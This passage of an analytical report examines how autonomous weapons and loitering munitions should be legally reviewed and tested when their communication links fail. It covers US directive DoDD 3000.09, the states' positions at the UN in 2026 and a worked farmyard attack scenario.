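Others argue that the weapon may make better decisions than its operator. Russia told a UN meeting in September that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A camera 200 metres from the target might well detect a bus that an operator would miss on a delayed, compressed picture, and testers can measure whether it does. But the camera can't detect a ceasefire, or an order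 to spare the target because intelligence officers have found out who is inside.

Limits on area and time are least convincing when the targets are people. A soldier can surrender or be wounded within seconds, so even a five-minute limit may be too long. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, and it wants to ban weapons that a person's presence can trigger. That position seems stronger than the general case against weapons that operate without contact, because no practical limit solves the problem.

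### The US directive on lost communications

The 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons, DoDD 3000.09, included a rule on lost links for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. If such a weapon was on an uncrewed vehicle and its communications degraded or failed, it could still attack targets that an authorised operator had already selected, but it must not select and attack new ones. Senior officials could approve weapons that fell outside this rule.

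The 2023 directive replaced the 2012 one and changed the test for semi-autonomous weapons, exempting them from senior review only if they have no autonomous mode. A drone meant to select its own targets after losing its link would normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The officials could approve it, so the directive does not ban such drones.

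| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep to them | It stops, or seeks an operator's input before continuing | It stops, or obtains an operator's input before continuing |
| Supervised defensive weapons that need no senior review | Those defending crewed vehicles and bases; they may not select people as targets | Also those defending uncrewed vehicles; objects only |
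| Changes to a weapon | Senior approval if the change takes it outside the exempt uses | New senior approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters when a weapon loses its link. The weapon could still seek input by sending a request that nobody receives, but it can't obtain any, so the 2023 wording requires it to stop.

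Under the exemption for supervised defensive weapons, an uncrewed ship could use such a weapon to shoot down incoming missiles while an operator watches. If the link fails, nobody is supervising the weapon, and the reason for the exemption no longer applies. A reviewer should find out whether the weapon then switches off or keeps operating.

Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the 2023 text revised the policy without radically changing it, and Breaking Defense reported that it added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. It is unclear how often officials have used the senior review. According to a 2019 report to Congress cited by Human Rights Watch, no weapon was known to have gone through it, and in 2023 a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons.

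There is no clear sign of a revision in 2026. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry for *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* lists versions from 2012, 2017 and 2023 and nothing later. Catalogues can be out of date, so this doesn't rule out a recent change.

### The missile test of July 2026

In July 2026 Anduril's uncrewed YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target while a human oversaw the release. The oversight suggests the link was working then, and there appears to be no public evidence that testers cut it at any point. A reviewer can therefore learn little from the test about what the aircraft would do out of contact. Because the target was digital, a reviewer also can't learn whether the aircraft would have distinguished a fighter from an airliner.

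A legal reviewer would need to consider two links here. One connects the operator to the aircraft, and the other carries updated target positions from the aircraft to the missile. Testers could cut the operator's link before approval, between approval and release, and after release. They could then cut the missile's link in flight and record whether the missile continues towards the last target position it received, searches with its own radar or destroys itself.

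### What other states have said

At the UN meetings of September 2026, several governments described how much control they think a person needs. Switzerland's statement is in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), and the others are in the transcripts already mentioned. The statements don't address lost links directly, so the last column is inferred from each government's position.

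| State | Published position | What it would mean for a weapon out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own form of human control | Limits set before launch could count as control |
| Türkiye | Control need not be constant or direct, and a weapon may act within parameters that a person authorised | Limits set before launch would count as control |
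| Austria | Humans must always remain in control, and states should negotiate a protocol | Depends on whether limits set before launch count as control |
| Switzerland | Ban some systems and regulate the rest | Depends on which group the weapon falls into |
| China | Develop rules within the existing convention, by consensus | Unclear |

The United States shares Russia's view that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Britain wants the work to stay within the convention and be based on the law of war.

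Much of the disagreement is about whether a person who sets limits in advance and then loses contact is still in control. Türkiye's answer is the clearest, but its examples of permitted functions are self-protection and navigation. Letting a weapon steer around a storm without permission is much easier to accept than letting it select a target.

The UN chair distinguished between an operator selecting a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of vehicles, and an operator authorising attacks on a class of vehicles, which leaves the weapon to determine which objects belong to that class. Authorising an attack on "these four launchers" therefore leaves much less to the weapon than authorising one on "any launcher in the valley".

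### The evidence a reviewer needs

The test manuals in the previous section don't describe a link-loss test, so the reviewer may have to ask for one. The timing of the link loss matters most, because the status of an operator's approval differs before, during and after target selection.

| What the testers do | What the weapon should do |
|---|---|
| Cut the link before the operator selects a target | Select nothing, and follow its lost-link routine |
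| Cut the link while the operator is confirming a target | Treat the target as unapproved unless the complete confirmation arrived |
| Cut the link after approval | Attack only that target, within its limits on area and time |
| Send an abort command that can't arrive | Stop at its limits, while the station warns that nothing has acknowledged the command |
| Let the approval expire in flight | Break off, as long as it can still physically turn away |
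| Move the target, or bring civilian vehicles close to it, after the cut | Break off, at a success rate that testers have measured |
| Restore the link after the approval has expired | Wait for a new approval |

As in other link-loss tests, testers should also cut the uplink and downlink separately. A weapon that has lost only its downlink can still receive an abort command, so the crew should send one even though they won't see the result.

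Most of these runs don't have to destroy a munition. Testers can fly the munition's camera and computer on another aircraft, run the software through an attack up to the last point at which the munition could turn away, and log the software's decision. They need to do this hundreds of times to show that wrong decisions are rare.

The reviewer also needs error rates for the conditions in which the force will use the weapon, including the local mix of vehicles, the weather and any decoys. As the example of the lorries showed, a single accuracy figure isn't enough. The UN's disarmament office lists workshops on realistic scenarios for autonomous weapons, each with legal questions attached (UNODA, 2026). A reviewer could add a lost link to scenarios like these.

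The 2023 directive's list of changes that call for new approval is a good starting point for deciding when to repeat a legal review. New enemy jammers, for example, could count as a substantial difference in expected countermeasures. The UN draft of December 2025 would require a review of changes that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets or what effects it has. Reviewers should add to the list any change to the lost-link timeout or to how long an approval stays valid, because either can alter how long a weapon acts alone, even if its targeting software stays the same.

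### A munition that loses contact after approval

Suppose an operator sees a missile launcher parked in a farmyard and approves an attack at 14:00. The loitering munition is 12 kilometres away and flies at 40 metres a second, so it will arrive at 14:05. At 14:02 a jammer cuts its link to the operator in both directions. At 14:03 a minibus full of people stops beside the launcher. The operator sees it on video from another drone and sends an abort command, which never arrives.

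The 2012 US rule on lost communications would not have stopped this attack, because a person had selected the target before the link failed. Article 57 now requires the attackers to cancel the attack, because the harm to the people in the minibus would probably be excessive, but they cannot. Whether they acted lawfully therefore depends largely on the precautions they took before the launch.

One precaution is an expiry time for the approval. If changes near the target occur independently, at an average of one every *m* minutes, the chance of at least one change in *t* minutes is

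1 − e<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>

In a quiet farmyard where something changes every two hours on average, the chance of a change is 4 per cent within five minutes, 5 per cent within six and 22 per cent within half an hour. Beside a road where the average is ten minutes, the chance is 39 per cent within five minutes. The law sets no acceptable percentage, and not every change would make the attack unlawful, but the calculation helps a commander see why a six-minute approval may be reasonable in one place and reckless in another.

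If the approval lasts six minutes, the munition would still arrive before it expires and hit the minibus. As a second precaution, the munition therefore needs to compare the scene with the picture the operator approved. A dive from 300 metres at 60 metres a second takes about five seconds. If the munition needs one second to compare the pictures and two to pull out, the last useful check comes three seconds before impact, and it can't react to anything that arrives after that. If tests show that it detects nine out of ten new vehicles, the chance that it attacks despite a vehicle arriving during the five-minute flight falls from 4 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

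Against a headwind of 10 metres a second, the munition would need six minutes and 40 seconds to reach the farmyard. That is longer than the expiry time allows, so it should break off on the way. It would then need somewhere to go with a live warhead. The reviewer should check that this place is empty and that the munition can make itself safe there, because a munition that breaks off correctly can still crash into a village.

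A stricter design would break off the attack whenever the link failed. That would have saved the people in the minibus without relying on image recognition, but jamming would then protect every launcher. The stricter design is easier to justify in a town. For a mobile launcher in open country, the two precautions together seem a reasonable alternative, provided that testers have measured how often the comparison fails.

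### The UN talks

States have discussed rules for these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus. The convention's expert group spent 30 days on the subject between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes how Russia, the United States and others weakened it. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, design and development. Legal reviewers could have used that wording to demand figures from testers. They still have a good argument for those figures, because it is hard to anticipate a weapon's effects without knowing how often it fails.

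By then 76 states supported negotiating a binding agreement, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority. Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations at the review conference in November, but the proposal failed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to binding rules.

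*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed mandate changed on the last night of the meeting. A mandate to negotiate a protocol became one for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2:00, a weaker text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 both had been removed. The meeting was closed and Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account of who objected to what is less certain than the result.

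Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Any state can still block a binding text in 2028. Until then, Article 36, the existing law of war and national policies such as the US directive remain the main rules for weapons that lose contact with their operators.

The December 2025 draft would require that autonomous weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" have a mechanism for destroying or disabling themselves. A weapon with only a remote off switch could meet that requirement, even though nobody could switch it off once the link had failed. Requiring any weapon that can attack without a link to have such a mechanism on board would close this gap.
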